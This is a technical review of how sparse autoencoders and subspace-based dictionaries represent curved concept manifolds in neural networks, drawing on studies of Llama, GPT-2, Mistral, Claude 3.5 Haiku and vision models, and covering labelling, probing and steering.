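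If all 77 latents were equally active, the 12 dominant ones would carry about 16% of the activation. They actually average 2.3% each and the other 65 average 1.1%, so the activation is spread thinly. Capturing a flat ring with half-axes would take four latents, or six allowing for a third dimension.

The count of 77 still overstates how finely the autoencoder divides the ring. A latent that is equally active on every month, such as one for dates in general, adds to the total activation but shifts the whole ring without changing its shape, so it doesn't help distinguish March from April. Projecting each latent's contribution onto the plane of the ring, as Dalili and Mahdavi did for their artificial features, would give a more accurate count.

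They also measured absorption in GPT-2 for ten families of concepts, including weekdays, months, colours and countries, using autoencoders with 24,576 latents and TopK, BatchTopK or Matryoshka training. Mean absorption was between 46% and 55%, so latents other than a family's main ones carried a large part of its representation. Tiling would produce high absorption, but these results do not show that tiling was the cause, because countries and animals need not lie on any smooth curve and discrete concepts may split for other reasons.

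### Counting the characters in a line

The clearest example of a tiled curve comes from Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which concerns text with a fixed line width, such as an old email or a printed judgment. To predict where a line will break, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains, even though its input tokens carry no character counts. The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and reinserted them at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the new breaks with high probability by the third line.

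The researchers used a *crosscoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that works with several layers of a model at once. Theirs had 10 million features, including the ten overlapping count features mentioned earlier. For most counts, two of these ten are active. The researchers averaged the layer 2 activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. These averages form a twisting curve, and six principal components account for 95% of their variance. Reconstructions of the activations from the ten features alone follow this curve closely, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

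This case does not fit neatly into the three regimes. The curve has $q=1$ and an $m$ of about 6, so a basis of half-axes would use 12 features, more than the ten here. But these features are local, and only about two are active at once, compared with about six for a basis. If neighbouring pairs count as positive and all others as negative, nine of the 45 pairs are positive and the average sign is −0.6. The negative average matches shattering, although the definition also requires a group much larger than $m$. Evidently, a curve that winds through many dimensions can be tiled by a group hardly larger than its basis.

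The six-dimensional subspace also affects the model's behaviour. Erasing it changed the prediction loss greatly only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the activation's component in this subspace with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. These interventions are stronger evidence for a manifold than a plot alone, because a plot can show structure that the model never uses.

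The model represents the current character count and the line width on two similar curves, and compares them by rotating one curve onto the other. An attention head, the component that lets one token use information from earlier ones, applies learned matrices to both representations and takes the inner product of the results. The matrices in one head align each count with a slightly greater width, so the inner product is large when the line is nearly full. Other heads use different offsets, so each is most sensitive to a different range of remaining characters, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes values that a single head would confuse.

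Later in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If $i$ characters remain and the next word needs $j$, the word fits when $i-j\ge 0$. This arrangement lets a flat boundary separate the words that fit from those that do not. On real text, such a boundary distinguished line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

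The same mechanism can also be described in terms of features, with each count feature interacting with several width features. The researchers regard the two descriptions as equivalent apart from reconstruction error, but the feature version needs many more pieces, which they call a "complexity tax". A rotation that is easy to state for the whole curve is hard to recognise in a list of interactions between patches. The tiling is still a usable description of the model, though the curve is a simpler one.

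T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of this work with open models and public sparse autoencoders. T-Tech wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and looked for the latents whose average activation varied most with position in the line.

| Model | Layer | Position variance a linear probe explains | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 79% | 97.1% |
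| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 87% | 93.9% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 36% | 78.8% |

A linear probe here is a regression that predicts position from the activation vector. In all three models, the peaks of the top 20 latents span almost the whole line. One Llama latent peaks near character 62 and falls off on both sides. The latents are less orderly in GPT-2, which also predicts line breaks poorly and has a less coherent curve. This suggests that the tiling depends at least partly on structure in the model, and that the autoencoder does not impose it on any input.

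The study extends the Llama evidence to another layer and another set of autoencoders, but it does not measure how many latents a manifold takes, because T-Tech chose 20 as a cut-off. In Llama and Gemma, the curve stays nearly unchanged when projected onto the span of the selected latents, but 20 directions are many more than the few the curve needs. The projection shows that the decoder contains the right subspace, but does not test whether the encoder produces the right activations. Because every line has the same width, a latent for "60 characters so far" also cannot be distinguished from one for "90 characters left".

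### Curve detectors in a vision network

Tiling can also occur without an autoencoder, as in the curve-detecting neurons of InceptionV1. Autoencoder latents trained on the same network also divide up the range of orientations. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* compares both to the character-count features and cites Liv Gorton's finding of a similar rippled geometry among the curve-detector latents. In this geometry, neighbouring directions are similar, more distant ones point partly in opposite directions, and still more distant ones are slightly similar again. The ripple arises when a model packs many distinguishable positions into a few dimensions.

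The evidence from neurons makes it harder to dismiss tiling as an artefact of the autoencoder, but it doesn't settle what happens in Llama. The Llama measurements come from the residual stream, which has no ReLU of its own to favour units that are active on one side of a threshold.

### Looking for near-duplicate directions

In the worst case that Michaud and colleagues describe, an autoencoder keeps adding latents to a common manifold and misses rarer concepts. If thousands of latents tiled a low-dimensional manifold, neighbouring decoder directions would be almost identical. To see how far the tiling goes, one can therefore check whether each latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity close to 1 with its nearest neighbour in the dictionary. This test needs no prompts or list of concepts, so it avoids hand-picking.

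Michaud and colleagues computed these similarities for autoencoders trained on language models and on vision models. They found some differences between the two, but the results were inconclusive.

The line-length study offers a more direct test, though only for one manifold. Crosscoders of different sizes learned count features with very similar ranges, which widened gradually towards the end of the line. The researchers see this as evidence that larger crosscoders don't keep tiling the manifold more finely. Unlike a circle, a line has a starting point, and they suggest that this fixes the position of the first patch and therefore the positions of the others.

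There was some splitting. Three features are active on roughly the same interval, from 20 to 45 characters, but one responds at all line widths, another responds more on wide lines, and the third responds more near the end of the line. The additional features distinguish a second variable rather than dividing the count into smaller intervals. A manifold that looks one-dimensional when only the count varies may therefore be part of a larger surface, with more area for features to tile.

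A lack of near-duplicates would rule out very fine tiling of circles and other simple curves, but not coarse tiling, because neighbours in the eight-latent tiling of the unit circle have a cosine similarity of only 0.71. Near-duplicates would not prove fine tiling either. If the circle's centre lies away from the origin, the latents may share a component that points towards it, which raises their similarity. With eight latents tilted 45 degrees towards the centre, neighbours have a similarity of 0.85. The comparison also needs to exclude dead latents, since their directions no longer reflect anything in the data.

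The check is weakest for manifolds with many dimensions, which are the most likely to take up a large share of the latents. In eight dimensions, 240 directions can all be at least 60 degrees apart, so an autoencoder could use 240 latents to represent a hollow sphere in that space without any two having a cosine similarity above 0.5.

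## Recovering whole manifolds by grouping latents or learning subspaces

When an autoencoder spreads a manifold over many latents, no single latent shows the manifold's shape. To recover the whole manifold, researchers can either group the latents of a trained autoencoder or train a dictionary whose basic unit is a flat subspace instead of a direction.

### Clustering decoder directions

Engels and colleagues found the circles of weekdays and months by grouping latents after training. They clustered latents whose decoder directions have high cosine similarity. For each cluster, they set all other latents to zero and plotted the resulting reconstructions. The method needs only the decoder and ordinary text, and no list of concepts.

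Grouping latents by direction works only if the latents for one concept point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues point out that neither capture nor shattering guarantees this. Latents that capture a manifold form a basis for its subspace, so they may be nearly perpendicular. When a manifold is shattered, the latents that cover its separate patches may point in quite different directions too.

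The method can fail on a circle centred on the origin. Suppose two latents are linked if their similarity is at least 0.5, the rule that Dalili and Mahdavi use for Mistral-7B, and each connected set is a cluster. The most compact code for the circle uses four half-axes, whose similarities are 0 and −1, so the rule leaves them unlinked. Six or more evenly spaced latents do form a single cluster, because each is linked to the next. If the circle's centre lies as far from the origin as the circle's own radius, all the latents share a component, and even neighbouring half-axes reach a similarity of 0.5 and are linked. Such an offset may have helped with the weekdays.

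Dalili and Mahdavi also used such clusters to measure redundancy. They compared the number of latents in each cluster with the number of principal components needed to explain 80% of the variance among its directions. The median ratio was 1.67 for an autoencoder trained on Mistral-7B and 2.18 for one trained on GPT-2. Even perpendicular directions would give about 1.25, so the typical cluster is only mildly redundant. However, clustering by direction may split one manifold across several clusters, in which case these ratios understate the redundancy.

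### Grouping latents by when they are active

Bhalla and colleagues group latents by their activity instead. For each input, they set $s_a=+1$ if latent $a$ is active and $s_a=-1$ if it is not. They then model the probability of the whole on/off pattern as

$$p(s)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_{a<b}J_{ab}\,s_a s_b+\sum_a h_a s_a\Big).$$

This is the Ising model. It comes from the physics of magnets, and neuroscientists have used it to describe neurons that fire together. The number $h_a$ accounts for how often latent $a$ is active, $J_{ab}$ is the coupling between two latents, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the other latents stay fixed, switching latent $b$ on raises the log-odds that latent $a$ is active by $4J_{ab}$. A coupling of zero means $b$ gives no information about $a$ beyond what the other latents give. Two latents that are correlated only through a third should therefore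 have no coupling.

$Z$ is a sum over every possible pattern, so computing it directly is infeasible for hundreds of latents. The fit instead maximises the probability of each latent's state given the states of all the others, which amounts to one logistic regression per latent. A penalty pushes poorly supported couplings towards zero. The artificial benchmark, with 512 latents, has about 131,000 couplings to estimate, while an autoencoder with 32,768 latents has about 537 million.

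The Louvain algorithm then sorts the latents into groups. It starts with each latent on its own and moves latents between groups as long as this increases the coupling strength inside groups relative to chance. It then treats each group as a single item and repeats. It uses the size of each coupling but ignores the sign, so it can find both captured and shattered manifolds. As a last check, Bhalla and colleagues apply principal component analysis to each group's activations. A sharp drop in variance after the first few components suggests a low-dimensional shape.

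The statistical theory behind this assumes that every on/off pattern can occur, which is not true of a TopK autoencoder. If exactly $k$ latents are active, the state of any one latent follows from the states of the rest. The penalty on couplings probably limits the damage. For Llama, Bhalla and colleagues used BatchTopK, which lets the number of active latents vary between inputs. Louvain also assigns each latent to exactly one group, so a latent that responds to both colours and weekdays will be missing from the group for one of those manifolds.

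### A small comparison and a new manifold

To choose a measure of similarity, Bhalla and colleagues took three latents for each of three manifolds (colours, weekdays and temperature) and compared every pair using five measures. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one latent is active when the other is) separated the manifolds cleanly. Cosine similarity between decoder directions and correlation between activation strengths both failed. The fifth measure was pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two latents are active together with how often they would be by chance.

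This is a very small test, with nine latents and only nine pairs from the same manifold. It may also be biased against cosine similarity, because the three latents per manifold may have come from the restricted R² test's selection procedure, which would have favoured directions that differ from one another.

The comparison also gives no reason to prefer the Ising model to conditional co-activation, which takes far less compute. The Ising model should have its greatest advantage on a shattered manifold, where latents are almost never active together, so conditional co-activation is near zero both within and between manifolds. Conditional co-activation worked in this test, which implies that the selected latents tend to be active together, so the test did not include the shattered case.

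For groups of latents representing weekdays and colours, Bhalla and colleagues found the continuous shape clearest when they projected the model's activation vectors onto the span of the group's decoder directions. Plots of the latents' activations, or of the partial reconstructions, were less faithful. The group is therefore useful mainly for locating the subspace, and the original vector gives the position within it.

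The full procedure recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias when applied to a BatchTopK autoencoder for Llama with 32,768 latents and a budget of 64. It also found a manifold nobody had specified in advance, which represents degrees of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. These results show that the method can find real structure, but not how often it does. Three recovered manifolds out of the nine known concepts are little evidence of how many it misses, and estimating the rate of false groups would require checking many groups at random. The new manifold is best treated as a hypothesis. Moving activations along it, as Bhalla and colleagues did for temperature and four other concepts, would test whether the model uses it.

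### Why diluted manifolds are the hardest to group

Bhalla and colleagues say that capture and shattering both produce clear groups, while dilution does not, because its couplings have mixed signs. But the algorithm ignores the signs, so they cannot be the whole explanation, and redundancy probably matters more.

In the diluted circle code with 24 latents, each active on half of the circle, a latent's state follows from the states of three others, its two neighbours and the latent directly opposite. It is active if both neighbours are active and inactive if neither is. If only one neighbour is active, the latent is active exactly when the opposite latent is inactive. The other 20 latents add no further information, so 36 of the 276 possible couplings are enough to describe the whole group. In pure shattering, by contrast, no two latents are active together, and the model needs all 276 couplings.

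Conditioning removes indirect correlations, but it also removes many of the links that would hold a redundant group together. A diluted manifold can therefore appear as a sparsely connected group of latents, which noise or a few latents with mixed selectivity could split or join to another manifold's group. This is a serious limitation for language models, because Bhalla and colleagues conclude that trained autoencoders are usually in the diluted regime. They call grouping latents after training a workaround and argue for dictionaries designed around geometric objects.

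### SASA: a dictionary made of subspaces

Dalili and Mahdavi propose such a dictionary, the *subspace-aware sparse autoencoder* or SASA. It arranges the decoder directions in $G$ blocks of $b$ directions each. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder first computes a list of $b$ coordinates for every block, $p_g=E_g x$. It then keeps the $s$ blocks whose coordinate lists have the greatest length $\lVert p_g\rVert_2$ and sets the others to zero. The reconstruction is

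$$\hat x=\sum_{g\in T}D_g\,p_g ,$$

where $T$ is the set of selected blocks and $D_g$ holds the directions of block $g$. There is no ReLU, so coordinates can be negative. Sparsity applies to the choice of blocks and not to the coordinates inside them. A circle can therefore occupy two directions of one block, with that block active all the way round.

The training loss adds a penalty to the reconstruction error:

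$$\text{mean}\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_g\lVert D_gE_g\rVert_* .$$

The matrix $D_gE_g$ turns an activation vector into the block's contribution. Its *nuclear norm* $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of its singular values, which measure how strongly the block uses each of its dimensions. The penalty pushes the smaller singular values towards zero, so a wide block can use fewer dimensions than it has. On artificial data, it left blocks matched to eight-dimensional features at an effective dimension of 7.9. It reduced the effective dimension of blocks matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, which is still far above one.

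Dalili and Mahdavi prove for a simple case that this loss favours whole features over fragments. The inputs contain one feature, spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$ in an $m$-dimensional space. Only one block may be active, each block has at least $m$ directions, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and $t^2/m$. Under these conditions, every solution with the lowest possible loss sends almost every input to a single block, and that block spans the feature's subspace.

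The penalty on a block does not depend on how often the block is active. Two blocks that each cover part of a circle both need the circle's two dimensions, so the penalty counts those dimensions twice. On the unit circle with $\lambda=0.1$, an independent calculation gives a minimum loss of 0.19 for one block, and 0.33 for two blocks that each cover a pair of opposite quarters. Under an L1 penalty, by contrast, extra directions lower the loss.

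The theorem does not cover inputs that combine several features. For such inputs, an iterative search can still identify blocks that overlap little if the dictionary is known, but Dalili and Mahdavi have no such guarantee for SASA's single-pass encoder. In practice, the artificial circle, sphere and helix each had one SASA block that responded across the whole shape, whereas TopK latents divided these shapes into local regions.

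They also argue that learning a subspace takes less data than learning a large set of fragments. Giving each of $N$ latents at least one example takes on the order of $N\log N$ inputs. Their bound for estimating a subspace is very loose, and gives more than half a million inputs for a circle at 10% error. In the noiseless setting they analyse, though, any $m$ independent activation vectors determine an $m$-dimensional subspace exactly, so two are enough for the circle. Real activations contain noise and other concepts, and neither figure can be used to predict how much data a full dictionary needs.

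### What SASA gains on GPT-2, and what it costs

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. Every model had 24,576 decoder directions and about 120 active coordinates per token. SASA grouped its directions into 4,096 blocks of six, with 20 blocks active per token.

| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Full first-letter absorption | 8.7% | 21.4% (BatchTopK) |
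| Mean absorption over ten concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% (Matryoshka) |
| Reconstruction score | 98.7% | 99.7% (BatchTopK) |

Full first-letter absorption is how often the main latents for a word's initial letter all fall below a threshold while another latent carries much of that information. The reconstruction score is based on the language model's prediction loss when reconstructions replace the real activations. The unmodified model scores 100%, and replacing the activations with zeros scores 0%. SASA scores 1.3 points below 100% and BatchTopK 0.3 points below, so SASA increases the loss about four times as much.

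SASA's improvement on families such as weekdays, countries and animals depends partly on scoring, because Dalili and Mahdavi score a whole SASA block as one unit but score ordinary latents one at a time. When they reduced the block width from six to two, mean family absorption rose to 43.4%, close to the Matryoshka figure. A wider block can hold more of a family, so some of the gain would appear even if SASA had found no special geometry.

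The first-letter test avoids this problem by scoring single coordinates in every model. The narrower blocks did almost as well on it (mean absorption of 13.9%, compared with 11.3%). However, all six coordinates of a selected block are usually non-zero, which makes a main coordinate less likely to drop to zero. Words that begin with S also don't have to lie on a curve, so the result is evidence of less absorption in general, not of better manifold recovery.

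In Mistral-7B, a more direct case, the dominant SASA block contains the complete ring of months in calendar order. Dalili and Mahdavi selected eight blocks that respond to month names, and two of them account for 67% of the total block activity on those words. The main 12 of the ordinary autoencoder's 77 month latents account for only 28%. SASA therefore gives a researcher far fewer units to examine, although the eight blocks, each of width eight, still contain 64 directions, compared with the autoencoder's 77. SASA and the ordinary autoencoder also came from separate training set-ups, unlike the models in the GPT-2 comparison. Dalili and Mahdavi also report that SASA blocks more accurately reveal which member of a family is present, although short written labels fit them slightly less well.

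### Block-Sparse Featurizers

Fel and colleagues arrived at a similar design at about the same time. Their *Block-Sparse Featurizers* come in three variants, all with the same linear decoder.

| Variant | Encoder | How it selects blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | a freely learned linear map | keeps a fixed number of blocks with the greatest length |
| Grassmannian | the decoder's own directions, times one learned number | as above; directions within a block are perpendicular |
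| Group Lasso | a freely learned linear map | shortens every block's coordinate vector by a threshold, down to zero |

The Group Lasso variant also adds the sum of the blocks' lengths to the loss. This resembles an L1 penalty, but a point's length is the same in any set of perpendicular axes, so the penalty doesn't vary with direction in the way that makes extra directions worthwhile under L1.

Fel and colleagues derive block sparsity from a statistical model. In the model, each concept is either absent or present, and a present concept's coordinates are equally likely to take any value inside a ball. The most probable explanation of an activation vector then balances reconstruction error against the number of active blocks. The model treats a concept as a filled ball in a flat space and contains no information about curves, so a block represents a circle and a disc in the same way. A researcher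 has to find the shape afterwards, for instance by plotting the block's contributions along their principal components.

Removing the ReLU is essential to all three variants. With signed coordinates, an $m$-dimensional subspace takes $m$ directions instead of about $2m$.

### A test on known manifolds, and two rival methods

Fel and colleagues tested the designs on artificial sums of circles, spheres, tori and single directions. They matched each shape with the block that best predicted its presence and measured how much of the shape's variance that block reconstructed. The best achievable score was 0.99.

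| Method | Score | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Block-Sparse Featurizers | 0.93–0.97 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.53 | |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

Francel proposed SMixAE for finding manifolds in language models. It also has multi-dimensional units but keeps a ReLU. Its score rose when Fel and colleagues allowed negative coordinates and selected units by their length.

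MFA, by Shafran and colleagues, has a deeper difficulty with sums. It divides activation space into regions, each with its own low-dimensional subspace, and reconstructs a vector as a weighted average of the subspaces' contributions. If a vector is the sum of one unit in a weekday direction and one unit in a perpendicular temperature direction, averaging the two contributions equally recovers only half of each. MFA could add a region for the combination, but then, like a dictionary of landmarks, it would no longer represent the two concepts separately. When Fel and colleagues added the contributions instead of averaging them, the score rose to 0.88. They describe this as a heuristic rather than a coherent statistical model.

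In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun compare one block of size $g$ with the TopK autoencoder's best $g$ directions. If $g$ equals $m$, an autoencoder that represents every shape perfectly with half-axes scores only 0.50, because the test leaves out half of its latents. A score of 0.53 is therefore not evidence of shattering. Allowing the autoencoder $2g$ latents would be a fairer test.

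The artificial data also follow the additive model that Block-Sparse Featurizers assume. The test shows that, when this model is true, Block-Sparse Featurizers work and MFA does not, but it cannot show which method's model describes a real network better.

### How many dimensions a visual concept uses

Fel and colleagues then studied a real network, DINOv3, an image model trained without human labels. Larger blocks always improve reconstruction, so reconstruction quality cannot determine the right block size. They instead looked for the size that let them describe the activations in the fewest bits, counting the bits for the choice of active blocks, their coordinates, the remaining error and the dictionary.

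Specifying which blocks are active takes fewer bits than specifying which individual latents are active. Picking 32 blocks from 8,192 takes about 300 bits, while picking 96 latents from 24,576 takes about 900. But larger blocks have more coordinates to describe. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest description for the Grassmannian variant. For the vanilla variant, the best size ranged from one to three dimensions, so in some settings blocks had no advantage over single directions.

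They also gave blocks up to 16 dimensions and measured how many each one used by its *stable rank*, the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest dimension. The average settled near three. Fel, Kowal and Byun suggest that this reflects the three-dimensional world that images depict.

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 show that the stable rank can be well below $m$. One 16-dimensional block responds to curves at every orientation. As the orientation $\theta$ turns through a circle, the block's contribution traces a closed loop, which Fel and colleagues split into harmonics. The first harmonic varies as $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, the second as $\cos2\theta$ and $\sin2\theta$, and so on. The first three account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Each harmonic occupies its own plane, so the loop spans at least six dimensions. If the variance divides evenly within each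 plane, the strongest single dimension has 29.5% of the total and the stable rank is about 3.4. An average stable rank near three in DINOv3 therefore does not imply that a three-dimensional block can hold a typical concept.

The second harmonic is the same for a curve and for that curve rotated by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues use it to explain why some curve-detecting neurons respond to two opposite orientations. They also call the multiplicity of autoencoder latents an artefact of the method. This is plausible for the latents, but the neurons are InceptionV1's own units. A ring of neurons with identical, narrow response curves also produces several harmonics, with more variance in the higher ones as the response curves narrow, so the harmonics and the neurons' tiling of orientations can both describe the same activity.

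### What a block can merge

With a fixed block size, a concept's flat space may not fit into one block. If $m$ is larger than the block, the concept has to be split across several blocks, as the six-dimensional line-position curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku would be with three-dimensional blocks. If $m$ is smaller, the block's remaining dimensions can represent something else.

Neither the penalty nor the selection rule in SASA prevents a block from using that room for a second concept. For two concepts in perpendicular subspaces, the nuclear norm is the same whether they share a block or have one each. The limit on active blocks can even favour sharing, because two concepts that often occur together then need only one active block instead of two. The SASA theorem does not rule this out, since it considers only one concept.

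One block that Dalili and Mahdavi found in GPT-2 may be an example. It responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of a six-dimensional space. The block could represent a single concept of calendar time or four separate concepts. We cannot tell which from the stable rank, because a block with two unrelated one-dimensional concepts of equal variance has a stable rank of 2, just as a circle does.

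The reducibility test of Engels and colleagues suits the question better, and researchers could apply it to the coordinates inside each block. If days and months occupied separate dimensions and were almost never active on the same token, the test would count them as separate features.

Merging may be a greater problem in language than in vision. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity does not match the structure of language or video activations, which may be hierarchical, overlapping or spread over time. SASA's results on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B show that blocks can still be useful for language, but no published comparison appears to measure how many language-model blocks contain one concept and how many contain several.

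## What each representation means for labelling, probing and steering

The three main uses of a sparse autoencoder's latents are labelling them to learn what a model represents, training small classifiers on them to read out particular facts (*probing*), and changing them to alter the model's output (*steering*). Capture, shattering and dilution affect each use differently, so a code that is poor for steering may still be good enough for finding every mention of a heatwave.

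### Labels for parts of a curve

Under capture, a single latent is one coordinate axis, and its label depends on where the axes happen to lie. Only the group of latents has a meaning that stays the same when the axes rotate. Suppose the seven weekdays sit evenly on a circle and four half-axes reconstruct it exactly. If one half-axis points at Monday, its latent is active on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday. If all four rotate 45 degrees towards Tuesday, the reconstruction is just as good, but the same latent is now active on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Someone reading its examples would probably label it "early in the week", although the model may not have that concept.

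Labels are much easier to write under shattering. Goodfire cites two Llama latents at opposite ends of the temperature curve, labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Each label is accurate for its part of the curve, but neither shows that the two latents belong to one scale. Readers can supply the missing order for weekdays from general knowledge, but a list of local labels for an unfamiliar curve, such as the one for measurement error in scientific text, might not reveal that there is a scale.

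Under dilution, several latents with similar labels cover the same stretch of the manifold. Some also respond to two separate ranges, so a short label has to be vague or leave one range out. Many of the colour latents in Llama respond this way.

Dalili and Mahdavi measured how well automatic labels work on GPT-2. A language model read passages that activate a unit, wrote an explanation of what they have in common, and used it to predict which new passages would activate the unit. The predictions were right 86.3% of the time for TopK latents, 87.7% for BatchTopK, 88.4% for Matryoshka, and 83.2% for the blocks of SASA, their autoencoder with subspaces as units. About 0.5% of units are active on any one token in both designs, so the lower score for blocks is not explained by how often they are active.

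Group labels can also be incomplete. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a block combining several related values is harder to describe in a sentence, as two of their GPT-2 blocks show. One was automatically labelled "titles and awards related to sports and competitions", but it also responds to the names of sports, which form a separate cluster inside the block. The other represents days, months, years and seasons, but the five passages listed as activating it most strongly all contain a weekday, so a label based on them would probably miss the other three categories.

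Ordinary latents score three to five points higher, but the scores only measure how well a label predicts when a unit is active. A block labelled "Months" could score perfectly, and so could twelve latents labelled "January", "February" and so on, even though neither set of labels shows that the model arranges the months in a ring. The averages also cover 1,000 units of all kinds, many of which may be unrelated to curves.

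Bhalla and colleagues make the stronger claim that examining directions one at a time will reveal no meaning or suggest a false one. Scores of 86% to 88% are hard to reconcile with that claim if it is meant to describe typical latents. Goodfire's milder claim, that each label may be locally accurate but miss the overall structure, fits the evidence better.

### Reading a value from a few latents

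The number of latents a probe needs depends on the regime. Under capture, the group's few coordinates are enough to identify any weekday. Under dilution, the probe needs many latents because each contributes only a small part of the position. Under shattering, one latent is enough to recognise one weekday, but recognising all seven takes nearly one latent per weekday.

Dalili and Mahdavi tested how well a few units identify the members of a family, using the ten families from their absorption study. For each family, they picked the units that best detect the family as a whole, either one SASA block with six directions or up to six ordinary latents. They then trained a logistic regression on those units to predict which member was present, such as Tuesday or Friday.

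| Limit on decoder directions | SASA | Best ordinary autoencoder (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| 24 | 94.8% | 86.7% |

We would expect this gap if ordinary autoencoders spread each family over many latents. However, the selection rule tends to exclude local latents, because a unit qualified only if it was active on at least half of a family's examples. A latent for Monday alone would be active on about a seventh of the weekday examples and would not qualify. Yet six such latents, each for a different day, could identify all seven days perfectly, since all six would be inactive only on the seventh day.

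Results from smaller autoencoders, with 12,288 directions and 30 active latents per token, suggest that this selection rule affected the results. Raising the limit from six latents to 24 did not change the accuracy of any of the three ordinary types, which stayed between 48% and 53%, presumably because no more latents qualified. The test shows that a SASA block can both detect a family and identify its members, but it does not rule out that six ordinary latents could do as well if they were chosen to identify the members.

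Often only one value matters. To flag text about extreme heat, for example, a researcher can simply check whether the extreme-heat latent is active, although absorption makes this check less reliable.

Global coordinates can be less convenient for such tasks. If one latent captures temperature as a straight line, its activation rises steadily with temperature, and no single threshold separates mild weather from both cold and hot. A linear probe on the two coordinates of the weekday circle cuts the circle with a straight line, so it can separate one day or several consecutive days from the rest, but not Tuesday and Thursday from the other five. If each day has its own latent, the probe can simply add the Tuesday and Thursday activations. Linear probes are less limited on curves that wind through more dimensions, which Modell and colleagues suggest may be one reason models use such curves.

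Local latents make it harder for a probe to generalise to new values. The probe learns a separate weight for each latent, so if its training examples stop at 80 degrees Fahrenheit, it learns nothing about a latent that is active only around 100. A probe on a shared coordinate can extend what it learned at lower temperatures to higher ones, at least where the curve is nearly straight.

### Adding one latent to an activation

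To steer with a latent, researchers usually add its decoder direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the model's activation vector. This raises the concept's intensity if the concept lies on a straight line, but if it lies on a curve, adding the direction generally moves the activation off the curve.

To see the size of the problem, suppose the weekday circle has radius 1 and each day has a latent pointing straight at it. The table gives an independent calculation of where a Monday activation ends up after adding another day's latent. Each cell shows the day nearest to the new position and that position's distance from the centre.

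| Latent added | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | halfway from Monday to Tuesday, 1.80 | Tuesday, 2.74 | Tuesday, 3.71 |
| Wednesday | Tuesday, 1.25 | Tuesday, 2.03 | Wednesday, 2.94 |
| Thursday | halfway from Tuesday to Wednesday, 0.45 | Thursday, 1.18 | Thursday, 2.14 |

Adding the Wednesday latent at strength 1 turns a Monday activation into a Tuesday one. At strength 3 the nearest day is Wednesday, but the activation is almost three times as far from the centre as any natural weekday activation. Adding the Thursday latent to Monday at strength 1 instead moves the activation towards the centre, where it barely represents any weekday. A strength of 2 works fairly well for Thursday but badly for Wednesday, so no single strength works for every target day.

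The difficulty comes from adding a new value without removing the old one. In a shattered code with one latent per day, setting Monday's latent to 0 and Wednesday's to 1 puts the activation exactly on Wednesday. Dilution makes this harder. In the 24-latent code described earlier, moving from Monday to Thursday means switching about ten latents off and about ten others on. Under capture, changing only one coordinate also moves the activation off the circle, but changing both together can reach any point on it.

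Bhalla and colleagues argue that steering through individual latents is often weak or brittle because it moves activations off the manifold. The calculation shows how this could happen. Their steering experiment did not test this explanation, because it used averages of activations instead of latents.

### Moving along the curve in Llama

In that experiment, Bhalla and colleagues divided each concept's range into five to ten equal bins and averaged Llama's layer 19 activations within each bin. They then marked evenly spaced points between each average, or *centroid*, and the next, and added each point's offset from the overall mean to the activation of a fixed prompt. For temperature, they recorded how likely the model was to continue with words such as "freezing", "chilly" or "hot".

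The probabilities changed smoothly and predictably from point to point, so position along these shapes affects what Llama writes. The experiment does not show that following the curve matters, because it did not test a straight path between distant centroids. As described, the procedure also suits a line better than a circle. A prompt in the middle of a line is near the mean, but no weekday is at the centre of the weekday circle, so the offset is added to the day already in the prompt.

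In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared steering along a curve with steering along a straight line. They asked Llama questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged its layer 28 activations over all questions with the same answer to get one centroid per answer. They fitted a smooth curve through these centroids, and a second curve to the probabilities the model gives to each possible answer without steering. To steer, they replaced the model's activation with each of 50 successive points between two centroids, following either the first curve or a straight line.

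Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday shifts the model's probability to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Steering along the straight line makes the probability jump between days that are not neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a post about this work, adds that the straight path can make the model predict words that are not days. This may be because the straight line passes near the centre of the circle, where the activation contains very little weekday information. On an ideal circle, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre.

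To measure how unnatural the outputs are, Wurgaft and colleagues define an energy for each path,

$$E=\int_0^1 \min_{q}\Big(-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i(t)\,q_i}\Big)\,dt .$$

Here $p_i(t)$ is the probability of answer $i$ when the activation is at point $t$ of the path, and $q$ ranges over the curve of natural outputs. The expression in brackets is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. Low energy therefore means the outputs stay close to those the model produces without steering.

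| Task | Energy along the curve | Energy along the straight line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
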